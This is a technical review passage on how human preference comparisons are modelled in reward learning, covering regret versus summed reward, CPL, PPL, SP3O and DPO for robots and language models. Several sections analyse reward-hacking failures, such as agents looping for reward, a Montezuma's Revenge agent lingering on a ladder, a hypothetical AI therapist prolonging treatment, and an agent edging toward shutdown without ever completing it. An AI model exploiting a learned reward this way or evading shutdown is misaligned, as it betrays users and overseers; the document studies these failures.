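For the second test, Knox and colleagues divided their 1,812 human choices at random into equal parts and learned a separate reward function from each part. When each part had about 180 choices or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, although the average score was nearly always slightly higher with regret. When each part had about 90 choices or fewer, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often. The difference in scores was significant for parts of about 36, 91, 181 and 362 choices, but not for parts of about 18 (p = 0.076).

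Regret also did at least as well as expected return (summed reward plus the optimal value of the last state) at every size. This is some evidence for including the value of the start state, though a model can lead to better policies without describing people better.

The good results for summed reward depended on the second round of data. With only the 1,437 choices from the first round, summed reward scored −12.7, far worse than moving at random, while regret scored 0.999. Knox and colleagues then added back all the second-round pairs except those with clips that ended early, and the scores did not change. The failure therefore came from the constant that summed reward leaves undetermined when clips have equal length. With the constant too high, the van probably kept driving instead of finishing the delivery.

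The reward function in this experiment was also simple, consisting of six numbers for features such as brick, coins and the destination. This function could not reward the van for being near the destination, even if people liked seeing it there. A neural network that takes the van's position as input could learn such a reward, so the good results for summed reward may not hold for more flexible reward functions.

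Knox and colleagues also tested the learned rewards on 100 other maps with the same true rewards. The regret model did better at some dataset sizes and about equally well at others, but none of the differences in average score was significant (p > 0.2).

### How the program estimates regret

The regret results rely on successor features, the expected feature amounts that the program stores for a fixed set of policies. For each stored policy π, the list ψ^π(s) gives these amounts from state s onward, and ψ^π(s, a) gives them if the agent first takes action a. If w is the list of rewards for the features, the estimated regret of a step is

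regret(s, a) ≈ max ψ^π(s) · w − max ψ^π(s, a) · w

where the dot means multiplying each amount by its reward and adding up the results. Each maximum is over the stored policies.

Suppose the program has stored two policies, one that drives straight to the destination and one that collects coins on the way. The van is considering a step towards the coins. The destination gives 50, each road square gives −1 and each coin adds 1:

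| Stored policy | From the current square | If the van first steps towards the coins |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 4 squares, no coins: 46 | 6 squares, no coins: 44 |
| Coin route | 7 squares, 5 coins: 48 | 7 squares, 5 coins: 48 |

The best value is 48 in both columns, so the step has no regret. If the fitting procedure changes the reward for a coin to 0, the coin route is worth 43 in both columns. The best values are then 46 and 44, so the step has a regret of 2.

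In practice, Knox and colleagues replaced each maximum with a weighted average that strongly favours the best stored policy, because the fitting procedure needs estimates that change smoothly. The estimated value of a state cannot exceed the true optimal value, since the agent could follow any of the stored policies. But the estimate can be much too low if none of the stored policies is good under the current rewards.

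Random reward functions produced enough useful policies for a small grid, but may not do so for a complex task. Knox and colleagues suggest learning some policies from demonstrations, or adding the best policy for the current reward estimate from time to time. The designer also needs a suitable list of features, which is harder to find when the reward is not a simple weighted sum.

### Why the standard model often works

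Knox and colleagues also tested mismatches on the 100 maps, by fitting summed reward to choices based on regret and fitting regret to choices based on summed reward. Each model did best with choices based on that same model. Fitting summed reward to regret-based choices did less harm than the reverse. So if people tend to judge by regret, most existing programs, which assume summed reward, have the less harmful mismatch.

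In 2023, Knox and colleagues explained why this mistake can be harmless. The regret model scores a segment by the sum of its optimal advantages, so with enough data, a program based on the summed-reward model learns those advantages. It then trains an agent to maximise their total, as if they were rewards.

If the program has learned the advantages exactly, the agent still behaves optimally. In every state, the best action has an advantage of 0 and every other action has a negative one. The agent can therefore never collect a total above 0, but it can always get 0 by taking the best action at every step. The best possible future is worth 0 from every state, so the total value of an action is

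Q(s, a) = A∗(s, a) + γ × 0 = A∗(s, a)

The actions with the highest total value are the same ones that were optimal under the true reward.

The equation also shows why the agent's discount factor no longer matters. In the earlier choice between a reward of 5 now and 6 one step later, an agent with γ = 0.5 trained on the true rewards would take the 5. If it were trained on the advantages of a person with γ = 0.9, it would wait, because those advantages already include the person's discounting.

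Optimal advantages also make learning easier when used as the reward. Potential shaping produces them when the number Φ(s) for each state is its optimal value V∗(s). The reward for each step already includes the step's long-term consequences, so the agent doesn't have to discover them. Knox and colleagues tested this on 100 maps with Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of actions by trial and error. Agents learned faster from advantages estimated from 100,000 noiseless comparisons than from the true reward, and faster still from the exact advantages.

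Knox and colleagues noted in the 2024 version of the paper that an agent that took the action with the highest estimated advantage did better than all of these. That agent needed no reinforcement learning, so treating the advantages as rewards wastes computation and practice even when it leads to the right policy.

### How errors can make a loop pay

A program with limited data learns the advantages only approximately. If it learns an advantage other than 0 for the best action in some state, the argument for optimal behaviour no longer holds. The most serious errors affect loops, which are segments that start and end in the same state.

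Exact advantages don't have this problem. In a deterministic task without discounting, the advantages around a loop sum to the same total as the true rewards, because the state values cancel. For example, in a corridor where each step has a reward of −1, a step away from the goal has an advantage of −2 and the step back has an advantage of 0. Both the advantages and the rewards sum to −2.

Suppose the program's estimates are all too high by 1.1, so a step towards the goal gets 1.1 and a step away gets −0.9. If all the clips have the same length, this error does not change the predicted choices, so the fitting procedure cannot correct it. An agent that takes the action with the highest number still walks to the goal. But an agent that maximises the total can step away and back forever, gaining 0.2 per round trip, which eventually exceeds the 5.5 it would get from walking five steps to the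 goal.

The opposite error can also do harm. If every loop has a negative total reward, the agent will try to end the task, even if the person wants it to continue.

Knox and colleagues tested this explanation on 90 very small maps. It was best to end the task on 60 maps and to go on forever on the other 30. They varied the number of comparisons, the clip length and whether there was noise, for a total of 1,080 runs. In each run, they compared an agent that treated the estimates as rewards with one that took the action with the highest estimate. The two performed equally well in all but 75 runs. In 73 of those, the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which agent did better. In the other two, both agents were near-optimal.

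This supports the explanation, but the maps were tiny, and a program made all the choices according to regret. The test also doesn't show what makes the best loop positive or negative in a particular run, so a designer cannot easily predict which way an agent will err.

### Two repairs

One repair is to subtract the highest number in each state from the numbers for every action in that state, so that the best action gets 0. On the 90 small maps, this removed the difference between the two agents. But Knox and colleagues advise against it because it can do harm if people judge by summed reward. Suppose an agent can take 5 and finish, or wait, getting 0 now and 6 on the next step, with no discounting. If the program correctly learns these rewards, the repair changes them to 0 for finishing, −5 for waiting and 0 for the later reward. The agent then takes the 5, although waiting would earn 6.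 If the designer is sure that people judge by regret, it is simpler to have the agent take the action with the highest number in each state.

The other repair is to include clips that end early and set the reward after the end to 0, as in the human experiment. A person who judges by regret is indifferent between an optimal step and a step after the end, since neither has any regret. Training on that person's choices therefore pushes the learned reward for optimal steps towards 0.

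On 30 maps, adding these clips greatly improved agents that treated the estimates as rewards and hardly affected agents that took the action with the highest estimate. The main text and appendix both report this, although one figure caption attributes the improvement to the wrong method. The highest estimate in each state moved closer to 0 without reaching it, so some bias towards or against ending the task remained.

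In the 2024 version, Knox and colleagues conclude that in tasks of varying length, summed reward works for regret-based choices only with this uncommon addition to the data. They warn against taking the result as a reason to trust the standard model. The result fits the success of Christiano and colleagues, whose episodes all had the same length.

### Rewarding the means to an end

Marklund and colleagues (2025) study a similar mistake, in which a program learns a reward that mixes what people want for its own sake with what they want because it leads to something else. They conclude that even a small amount of mixing can produce the worst possible policy.

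Their example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. When it tries to move on, it has only a small chance of reaching an intermediate state, which has a reward of −1. From there it can stay or move to the goal, which has a large reward. After the goal, it returns to the common state.

Suppose the chance of leaving the common state is 1 in 15 per step and the goal gives a reward of 20. If the agent always moves on, a round takes 17 steps on average, of which 15 are in the common state. The agent earns 20 − 1 = 19 per round, or about 1.12 per step.

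The value of each state depends on how much the agent will earn from there compared with this average. At the goal, the agent earns 20 in a step that would normally earn 1.12, so the goal is worth 18.88 more than the common state. The intermediate state comes one step earlier and has a reward of −1, so it is worth 1 + 1.12 = 2.12 less than the goal:

| State | True reward | Value compared with the common state |
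|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate | −1 | 16.76 |
| Goal | 20 | 18.88 |

Suppose a person who judges by bootstrapped return compares single steps from the same state. Both steps earn that state's reward, so the choice depends only on the values of the states they lead to. Marklund and colleagues prove that a program that assumes summed reward and learns one number for each state will learn these values, up to a constant, instead of the rewards, even with unlimited data.

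An agent that treats the values as rewards gets 16.76 for every step it stays in the intermediate state. A full round would give it only (16.76 + 18.88)/17, or about 2.10, per step. So it stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest average possible in this task.

Longer clips contain more reward relative to the value of the last state, so the program learns a mixture of reward and value. But with these numbers, the agent still stays in the intermediate state if the learned reward is 87% true reward and 13% value. If the goal gives 1,000 and the chance of leaving the common state is 1 in 1,000, about 0.2% value is enough to keep the agent there, because it reaches the goal so rarely that moving on earns only slightly more true reward per step than staying.

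According to Marklund and colleagues, this failure is likely when the agent cannot return often to high-reward states but can easily stay in or return to a state with high value and low reward. They point to an agent that Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained on the game Montezuma's Revenge in 2018. The agent had to climb a ladder on its way to a key, but it stayed at the top indefinitely because the learned reward was high there. This matches the theory, but the learned reward could also have been high there simply because climbing the ladder usually comes just before something rewarding.

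Their other examples are hypothetical. An AI therapist might learn that it is good when a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder resists a compulsion for a minute. A cured patient would need no more sessions, so the therapist could get more reward by repeating the short exercise than by moving on to longer ones. If people want an agent to shut down, a program might reward the agent for steps towards shutting down. The agent could then keep taking such steps without ever shutting down.

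### Why the two results differ

Marklund and colleagues point out that Knox and colleagues reached a different result for optimal advantages. The two kinds of learned reward differ greatly in the intermediate state, where the optimal advantage is 0 for moving to the goal and −2.12 for staying, since staying postpones the goal. An agent that treats these numbers as rewards moves to the goal, as the person wants.

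A state's value is high whenever the agent is in a good position, so an agent that treats values as rewards can collect the same value repeatedly. An advantage depends on how the agent's position changes, so an agent that treats advantages as rewards can't profit from repeatedly leaving a good position and returning. The loss from leaving cancels the gain from returning.

Comparisons of steps from the same state cannot show which kind of number the program should learn. In the intermediate state, people's choices show only that moving is better than staying by 2.12. Values of 18.88 and 16.76 fit these choices as well as 0 and −2.12 do. A program that gives one number to each state can't learn an advantage, because an advantage depends on the action.

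If the program gives a number to each action in each state, comparisons of steps from different states can determine what that number represents. If the person judges by regret, which subtracts the value of the starting state, the program learns advantages. If the person judges by bootstrapped return, which does not subtract that value, the program learns the reward plus the value of the next state.

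The people in the delivery experiment were somewhere in between. If people compared single steps using the weights fitted to the choices in that experiment, staying in a state would score its reward plus 0.41 (0.94 − 0.53) times its value. In the three-state example, staying in the intermediate state would score −1 + 0.41 × 16.76, or about 5.9 per step, while a full round would average about 2.0, so the agent would still stay.

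This calculation is only a rough guide, since the weights come from three-move clips in one small game. But it shows that treating the learned numbers as rewards can be unsafe even when regret fits people's choices better than summed reward does. Adding clips that end early would not help here, because the three-state task never ends and adding a constant to every reward therefore does not change what the agent does.

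### When the environment or the rater's beliefs are wrong

Even exact advantages may stop working when the environment changes. Suppose a robot can reach its charger in three steps through a left door or five steps through a right door, with a reward of −1 per step. Where the routes divide, going left has an advantage of 0 and going right has one of −2.

If someone locks the left door, a robot that tries to go left stays where it is. Under the true reward, each failed attempt gives −1, so the robot should take the right door. When the old advantages are used as rewards, each failed attempt gives 0 and going right gives −2. The robot therefore keeps pushing against the locked door, even if it knows the door is locked and plans perfectly.

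Knox and colleagues proved that the optimal policies stay the same for the task in which the advantages were calculated, so this example does not contradict their result. The rewards they learned from human choices in 2022 could be used on new maps because each reward was attached to a feature, such as brick or coins. A table of advantages for the squares of the old map would have been of little use on the new ones.

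Advantages also depend on what the rater believes. In Marklund and Van Roy's wrap-around grid, the rater's mistake becomes part of the agent's goal, so the agent walks into the wall even when it is given a correct map.

If the raters understand the task and the agent will work only in the environment they judged, learning advantages may be enough. If the environment may change, or the agent is supposed to improve on the raters' understanding of the task, the program has to separate what the raters want from how they think the agent should get it, which is possible only if its preference model matches how they judge.

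## Learning a policy directly, and language models

If people judge by regret, the numbers learned from their choices already show which action is best in each state, so a program may not need a reward function. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023), by Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, uses this idea to fit the agent's policy directly to the choices, a method usually called CPL. Language models learn from comparisons in a closely related way, although in their case regret and the plain sum of rewards often predict the same choices.

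### Scoring a clip by the policy's probabilities

CPL uses a slightly different definition of optimal behaviour. The agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour, which is α times the entropy of its policy, a measure of how unpredictable its actions are. The best policy then gives every action some probability, and better actions get more. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, give the exact relationship, which Brian Ziebart derived in 2010:

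π∗(a|s) = exp(A∗(s, a)/α)

Taking the logarithm of both sides gives the advantage in terms of the policy:

A∗(s, a) = α log π∗(a|s)

Suppose α = 1 and the best policy goes left 80% of the time and right 20%. The advantages are then log 0.8 = −0.22 and log 0.2 = −1.61. Even the better action has an advantage slightly below 0 because of the bonus for variety, but its advantage approaches 0 as α does.

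The regret model scores a segment by the sum of its advantages, so the score becomes

score(σ) = α Σ log π∗(aₜ|sₜ)

A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so with α = 1 the score is the log of the probability that the best policy would choose all the clip's actions in the states shown. If that policy goes left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2 in each of two states, it goes left in both with probability 0.64 and right in both with probability 0.04. The logistic rule then predicts that people prefer the clip with two left moves with probability 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%.

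The program doesn't know π∗, so it puts a neural network π in its place and adjusts the network until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. For one comparison, with a plus sign for the preferred segment and a minus sign for the rejected one, the loss is

loss = −log logistic(α Σ log π(aₜ⁺|sₜ⁺) − α Σ log π(aₜ⁻|sₜ⁻))

A discounted version multiplies each term by γᵗ. As Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out, CPL avoids the repeated estimation of optimal values that makes the regret model computationally intensive. It also needs no reinforcement learning, because fitting the network is ordinary supervised learning.

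The probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so the program cannot raise the score of every action by the same amount, as it can when it learns rewards or advantages without this limit. But it can still shift probability towards actions that appear in no clip. Suppose a state has three actions, and the data contain only a preference for the first over the second:

| Policy | Preferred action | Rejected action | Action not in the data |
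|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.91 |

The preferred action is twice as likely as the rejected one under both policies, so both have the same loss, even though policy B nearly always takes an action that nobody has judged. Hejna and colleagues dealt with this by multiplying the rejected segment's term by a number λ below 1. With λ = 0.5 and α = 1, the difference in scores is 0.09 for policy A and −1.06 for policy B, so policy A has the lower loss.

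A learned policy, like a table of advantages, may stop working when the environment changes, but researchers still find the simplicity of learning a policy directly attractive. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) treats the plain sum and regret as the two mainstream models, and uses CPL for regret because CPL avoids reinforcement learning. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on a version of CPL to learn safe policies from stored data.

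### Which policy produced the clip

CPL scores an action by what the best policy could achieve afterwards, whichever agent is in the clip. Cho and colleagues argue that this amounts to treating every clip as the work of an optimal agent. Their method, policy-labelled preference learning (PPL), instead measures regret against what the agent in the clip can expect to achieve:

regret(s, a) = V∗(s) − Qπ(s, a)

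Here π is the policy that produced the clip. Suppose an agent can take a difficult route, worth 20 to a skilled agent and 5 to a clumsy one, or an easy route worth 10 to either. Leaving out the bonus for variety, the first step of each route has these regrets:

| First step | Regret in CPL | Regret in PPL |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult route, skilled agent | 0 | 0 |
| Difficult route, clumsy agent | 0 | 15 |
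| Easy route, either agent | 10 | 10 |

If people judge as PPL assumes, they prefer the difficult route for the skilled agent and the easy route for the clumsy one. Without a record of which agent made each clip, these preferences look contradictory. Cho and colleagues call this likelihood mismatch, because the program can mistake the agents' different abilities for chance in the environment.

They prove that the new score can also be written using policies alone:

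−regret(s, a) = α log π∗(a|s) − α D(s, a)

The first term is CPL's score. The second is a penalty, where D adds up the expected Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the clip's policy and the best policy at later steps. KL divergence measures how much two policies differ and is 0 when they give every action the same probability. If the clip comes from the best policy, D is 0 and PPL reduces to CPL. In practice, the program estimates D from the later steps in the same clip.

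This score can count the same later mistake at every step of a clip, which makes it an odd description of how people judge. Suppose a clip shows an agent taking three perfect steps, but the agent will later waste 4 units of reward. Without discounting, each step has a regret of 4 because the later mistake lowers the agent's expected return at every step, so the total is 12. A person who counted the mistake only once would judge the clip less harshly.

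Cho and colleagues tested PPL on six robot-arm tasks, using recorded behaviour supplied by Hejna and colleagues and a more varied dataset they added from agents with success rates of 20% and 50%. A program labelled pairs of 64-step clips by its estimate of regret. In some tests it compared every clip with every other, and in others it used each clip in only one comparison. The table shows success rates in per cent, averaged over the six tasks. P-IQL first learns a reward from the comparisons, and imitation copies the preferred clips.

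| Dataset | Imitation | P-IQL | CPL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, all pairs | 58.4 | 62.7 | 50.9 | 68.2 |
| Original, one comparison per clip | 55.4 | 68.7 | 51.1 | 71.7 |
| Varied, all pairs | 42.7 | 52.3 | 34.1 | 57.5 |
| Varied, one comparison per clip | 44.0 | 57.8 | 40.4 | 66.2 |

PPL did better than CPL in 22 of the 24 combinations of task and dataset, but better than P-IQL in only 14. It consistently beat P-IQL at picking from a bin, pressing a button and opening a drawer, but consistently did worse at opening a door. PPL used about 6% as many parameters as P-IQL, which learns a reward function and value functions as well as a policy.

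CPL did worse on average than imitation, which does not use the rejected clips. Cho and colleagues warn that their labels may be noisier than those in the original experiments, because they did not retrain the program that estimated regret. But all the methods used the same labels, so the comparison was fair in that respect.

If nobody knows which policy made a clip, PPL can treat the actions shown as certain. This made little difference on the original data but made results substantially worse on the varied data, where knowing the policy matters most. In a separate test where the agent gathered new clips as it learned, PPL roughly matched PEBBLE, the plain-sum method, without practising before the comparisons began, as PEBBLE does.

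### Learning from fresh clips

SP3O, the algorithm by Assmus and colleagues, also uses no reward function, but learns from new clips throughout training. Because its preference model includes the person's estimate of what happens after the clip, the two clips can start in different places, and chance can affect the outcome.

The algorithm collects several judgements of each pair and uses the logistic rule to estimate the difference in score between the clips. If 40 of 50 judgements favour the first clip, the estimated difference is log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. The algorithm then makes the preferred clip's actions more likely under the policy, with a larger adjustment for a larger difference. To keep learning stable, it limits the benefit from changing any action's probability by more than 20% relative to the policy that produced the clips.

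Assmus and colleagues prove that, if estimates of the future are accurate, improving the policy on short segments changes it in the same direction as improving it on the whole task. This holds because the estimate at the end of a segment accounts for everything that comes after it. The proof requires the segments to come from the current policy, so the algorithm keeps collecting new ones.

The experiments compared SP3O with three methods that evaluate complete runs, on three simulated robots. As the task became longer, the other methods mostly got worse, while SP3O held steady or improved. At the longest durations, SP3O outperformed all three on each robot with at least one of the segment lengths tested (5, 20 and 50 steps). This somewhat overstates SP3O's advantage, because a user wouldn't know in advance which length to choose.

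The test also gave the simulated rater knowledge that people lack. The program estimated how well the agent would do after a clip from what the agent actually did next. The test also used an unrealistic number of judgements. For a 1,000-step task with 50-step clips, the setup works out to 900 pairs per update and 50 judgements per pair, or 45,000 judgements for each of 100 updates. Assmus and colleagues accept that the method suits only cases where feedback is easy to obtain, and suggest using AI judges or a learned model of the rater.

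### An answer as a single step

Language models usually learn from comparisons of two complete answers to the same prompt. If each answer is treated as one step, the regret and summed-reward models predict the same choices, and the loss does not depend on the discount factor. The explanation for what happens next still differs between the two models.

In 2023, Knox and colleagues looked at how developers had trained ChatGPT, the dialogue system Sparrow and other assistants. The developers treated the learned score as a reward and trained the model to maximise it for each reply separately. In a conversation with several turns, this amounts to setting the discount factor γ to 0, so later turns don't count. This choice conflicts with the usual use of rewards, which are meant to be added up over the whole task, and Knox and colleagues found no explanation for it.

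Suppose an assistant can answer a vague question immediately, for a reward of 3, or ask what the user means, for a reward of 0 now and 5 after the next turn. Answering immediately is better if the discount factor γ is 0, but asking is better if γ is 0.9, because the later reward is then worth 4.5. A person who judges only the reward of the current reply prefers the immediate answer 95% of the time whatever γ is, so their comparisons can't be used to choose γ.

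With no discounting, a person who judges by regret sees that answering at once gives up 2 units of reward, and prefers the clarifying question 88% of the time. The program learns an advantage, which already includes the effect of later turns, so the assistant should give the reply with the highest score. Knox and colleagues point out that the code is the same whether the score is read as a reward or as an advantage. Reading it as an advantage justifies what developers were already doing, without assuming that later rewards count for nothing.

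The mathematical argument is persuasive, but its conclusion depends on how raters judge replies. If they rate a clarifying question lower because it does not answer the prompt, the score is not an advantage, and choosing the highest-scoring reply is short-sighted. The evidence that people favour regret when comparing behaviour comes mainly from small driving games, so it is a weak guide to how they rate conversations.

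Developers may also want a real reward, for example so that a model can learn from the long-term results of its conversations. Knox and colleagues say that the regret model offers a more consistent way to learn one, but the program would have to re-estimate optimal advantages after each change to the reward. They consider this an open research problem for something as large as a language model.

### Direct preference optimisation

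Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward function in much the same way as CPL. It starts from a reference model π_ref, usually the language model before this stage of training, and penalises the new model for moving away from it. For a prompt x and an answer y, the new model should maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

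where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best model multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β), then divides by a number Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to 1. Rearranging this gives the reward:

r(x, y) = β log[π∗(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is hard to compute because it is a sum over every possible answer, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt and cancels in the logistic rule. The program therefore needs only the first term, with the model it is training in place of π∗. Suppose training raises the preferred answer's probability from 2% to 4% and lowers the rejected answer's from 1% to 0.5%. The ratios are 2 and 0.5, so with β = 1 the predicted probability of the observed preference is 2/(2 + 0.5), or 80%.

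The term that cancels is also the value of the prompt, the best average reward the model can achieve after subtracting the penalty. What remains is the reward minus this value, which is an advantage, so DPO fits either reading of the choices. If the reference model gave every answer the same probability, it would also cancel, leaving CPL's score for a single step.

Cho et al. show that their method reduces to DPO if the reference policy produced both segments. Cho et al. and Assmus et al. both warn that DPO's derivation does not hold for tasks where chance affects what happens between steps. This is not a problem when a language model writes a single answer, because the model's choice of words completely determines the text.

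### Tokens as steps

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so one can treat each token as a step and the text so far as the state. Knox and colleagues warn against confusing these steps with turns in a conversation. Choosing tokens in order is a practical way to produce one reply, and the user does not respond until the reply is finished.

In the version set out by *From r to Q* (2024), both answers start from the same prompt and finish with an end-of-text token, after which there is no more reward. These are the conditions under which regret and the plain sum agree. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) and *TIS-DPO* (2024) prove the equivalent result for discounted sums. The advantage of a token under any policy is the reward plus the change in value, rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ). In the sum over an answer, the intermediate values cancel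 as they do for regret, which leaves

Σ γᵗ rₜ = V(prompt) + Σ γᵗ A(sₜ, aₜ)

Suppose an answer has three tokens with rewards of 0, 0 and 6, and the value is 4 at the prompt, 5 after the first token and 3 after the second. The advantages are then 1, −2 and 3, which sum to 2, the total reward of 6 minus the prompt's value of 4. The prompt's value is the same for both answers being compared, so it doesn't affect the choice between them.

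The discount factor matters again when each token is a step. With γ = 0.99, the 100th token has a weight of only 0.37, so an error there counts much less than the same error at the start. This weighting is hard to justify when a reader judges the finished answer.

The preference models also differ in how they compare unfinished answers. If all the reward comes at the end, two half-written proofs have the same summed reward, even if one has already gone wrong. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) makes a related criticism of DPO, whose preference model covers complete answers and does not specify which partial answer is better.

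*TokenRatio* (2026) fills this gap with a separate logistic choice at every token position. It applies the whole answer's label at each position, so the preferred answer's opening should also score higher. This gives the program far more training signal, but the assumption that the preferred answer is better at every position is often doubtful. A solution whose only mistake is on the last line may lose the comparison despite having the better beginning.

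### Sums and averages

Robot clips are usually equal in length, but language models' answers are not. Suppose one answer has 10 tokens that score 1 each, and another has 30 tokens that score 0.5 each. A preference model that sums the scores gets 10 and 15, and predicts that people will prefer the longer answer over 99% of the time. A model that averages the scores gets 1 and 0.5, and predicts that people will prefer the shorter answer 62% of the time.

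In their language-model experiments, Assmus and colleagues averaged the log-probabilities of the tokens to avoid problems with varying length, but this also changes the assumed preference. An extra sentence that is useful but less so than the rest raises the sum and lowers the average, so averaging implies that people would prefer the answer without it. The cold-water experiments found a similar pattern in people's memories of discomfort, but that is little reason to expect it from someone reading an answer.

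Averaging also breaks the agreement between summed reward and regret. Suppose the best possible answer to a prompt has a total reward of 8, without discounting:

| Answer | Total reward | Average reward | Total advantage | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 6 | 3 | −2 | −1 |
| 4 tokens | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The longer answer has the higher total under either model. The shorter answer has the higher average reward, but the longer one still has the higher average advantage. The value of the prompt no longer cancels because the program divides it by 2 in one case and by 4 in the other.

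Comparisons of average scores also can't determine whether a constant has been added to every token's score. Adding 1 to each token's score raises the average by 1 for a response of any length, but it raises the sum by 2 for a two-token response and by 4 for a four-token response. If the program later sums scores it learned from averages, this undetermined constant can make the model write too much or too little.

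### Scores for parts of an answer

A choice between two answers does not show which words made the difference. Many ways of dividing an answer's total reward among its tokens fit the same choices, so estimating per-token rewards requires a further assumption. *TIS-DPO* gives tokens estimated weights, and *TGDPO* (2025) uses an existing estimate of token rewards to guide DPO.

Units larger than tokens may suit people's judgements better. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) divides text into meaningful segments according to how uncertain a language model is about what comes next. In one example, a model that scored individual tokens gave high rewards to word fragments and repeated sentences, while the model that scored segments gave the repeated sentences low rewards. This is only an illustration, but it shows how a token's score can lack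 a sensible interpretation.

*Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) reports a broader test on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model ranks answers correctly. Reward models that scored sentences beat those that scored whole answers by 2.7% on average. This suggests that sentences are a useful unit for learning, although the raters may still have judged each answer as a whole.

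Assmus and colleagues trained GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, to continue provocative prompts without becoming toxic. They treated one sentence as preferred to another if an automatic classifier gave it a toxicity score at least 0.05 lower. SP3O reduced toxicity about as well as P3O, a similar method that compares whole continuations, and both did better than a version of DPO that collects new comparisons during training.

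When the continuations grew from 64 tokens to 128 and 256, SP3O reduced toxicity sooner, while the other two methods slowed down. One reason is that longer texts contain more sentences to compare. The final balance between low toxicity and staying close to the original model remained similar for each method, so the benefit was mainly speed. The classifier scored each sentence without estimating what would follow, so the experiment did not test SP3O's assumption that people look ahead.

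### Conversations and agent runs

In a conversation, the plain sum, regret and models that look ahead can lead to different choices, because the user's replies come between the language model's actions and are partly random. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, to their knowledge, developers did not yet widely use multi-turn preferences in training.

*InterMT* (2025), a study of conversations that mix text and images, models preferences in two ways. In one, the reward model learns which of two candidate replies to the same conversation so far is better for the current turn. In the other, it learns which of two complete conversations that start from the same question is better overall.

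Raters comparing possible next replies may differ in how far ahead they look. In the earlier example, a rater who considers only the current turn prefers the immediate answer, while one who considers the whole conversation prefers the clarifying question. A score learned from both raters' choices is partly a reward and partly a forecast of later reward. Adding up these scores over the conversation could count the benefit of the clarifying question twice, once when the assistant asks it and again when the assistant gives the better answer.

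When people compare complete conversations, their judgments reflect the later benefit but also the user's contribution. Suppose an assistant makes the same guess about what a vague question means in two conversations, and the guess happens to be right in only one. The lucky conversation has the higher summed reward, but the two guesses have equal regret because the assistant made the same decision with the same information.

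The design of recent training methods usually settles these questions. *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies DPO to pairs of spoken replies to the same conversation history. It uses automatic scores for meaning, sound and style to pick the better reply, so the model learns to plan ahead only if those scores are higher for replies that help later in the conversation.

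*Towards Proactive Personalization through Profile Customization for Individual Users in Dialogues* (2025) scores a whole dialogue by a weighted sum of its turns' scores. At each turn, a program checks the model's guess about the user's preferences against the correct answer, for example for completeness and consistency. With equal weights, this is summed reward with each turn as a step. This method suits tasks where every turn has a correct answer, but it assumes the form of the score instead of learning it from people's comparisons.

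The same issues arise with AI agents that carry out long tasks, such as fixing a fault in a program. If a rater sees only the first 20 steps of two attempts, neither agent may have fixed anything yet, so their summed rewards can be equal even though one has found the fault and the other is editing the wrong file. If the rater prefers the first agent, a learning algorithm based on summed reward would have to assign reward to finding the fault itself, as with capturing the queen in chess.

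## Whether people can be led to follow a model

A designer could also tell raters what to judge. If the learning algorithm assumes summed reward, the designer could ask them to judge only what each agent has achieved so far, and if it assumes regret, which agent is making better decisions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose the general approach of keeping the algorithm's preference model and changing how people express their preferences to match it. The aim is to change the segment statistic people use to choose between segments without changing their reward function.

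They give two reasons for trying to lead people to follow a model. First, any description of how people choose will miss individual differences and influences that are hard to model. Second, a designer might want people to follow a different model from the one they naturally follow, because it takes less computation or has a guarantee such as identifiability.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reported three experiments in 2025 and added two follow-ups in the 2026 revision. In each one, people learned the rewards of a small grid game and then compared short clips of it. The researchers assigned them at random to a control group or to a group steered towards a particular model. The table shows how often people chose the clip that the target model favours:

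| Method | Target model | Control group | Steered group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the screen | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Score on the screen | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training, same game | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training, new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, same game | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| New question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
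| New question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| New question, game with tunnels | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| New question, game with tunnels | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% |

### Putting the score on the screen

The first experiment used the delivery game from 2022 and its question, "Which shows better behavior?" While they compared clips, 39 people saw the partial return of each clip, 43 saw its regret, and 42 saw neither. Although nobody told them to use the numbers, seeing partial return moved choices towards the partial return model by 27 percentage points, and seeing regret moved them towards the regret model by 20 (p < 0.01 for both).

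Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues meant this as a test of whether they could influence people's choices at all. It is not a practical method, because making the display requires the reward function that the program is supposed to learn.

The program also learned better reward functions from the steered groups. With summed reward, the steered group's choices led to near-optimal driving more often than the control group's at every dataset size except the largest, where the two did equally well. But some of this improvement may have come from differences in the clips the groups compared. A second round of data collection added pairs in which one clip ended early, which learning with summed reward requires to determine the constant. These pairs made up 46% of the data from the group steered towards summed reward and 21% of the control group's. The researchers also lost the records of the people they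 excluded, so nobody can check whether exclusions differed between the groups.

### Training people to calculate the score

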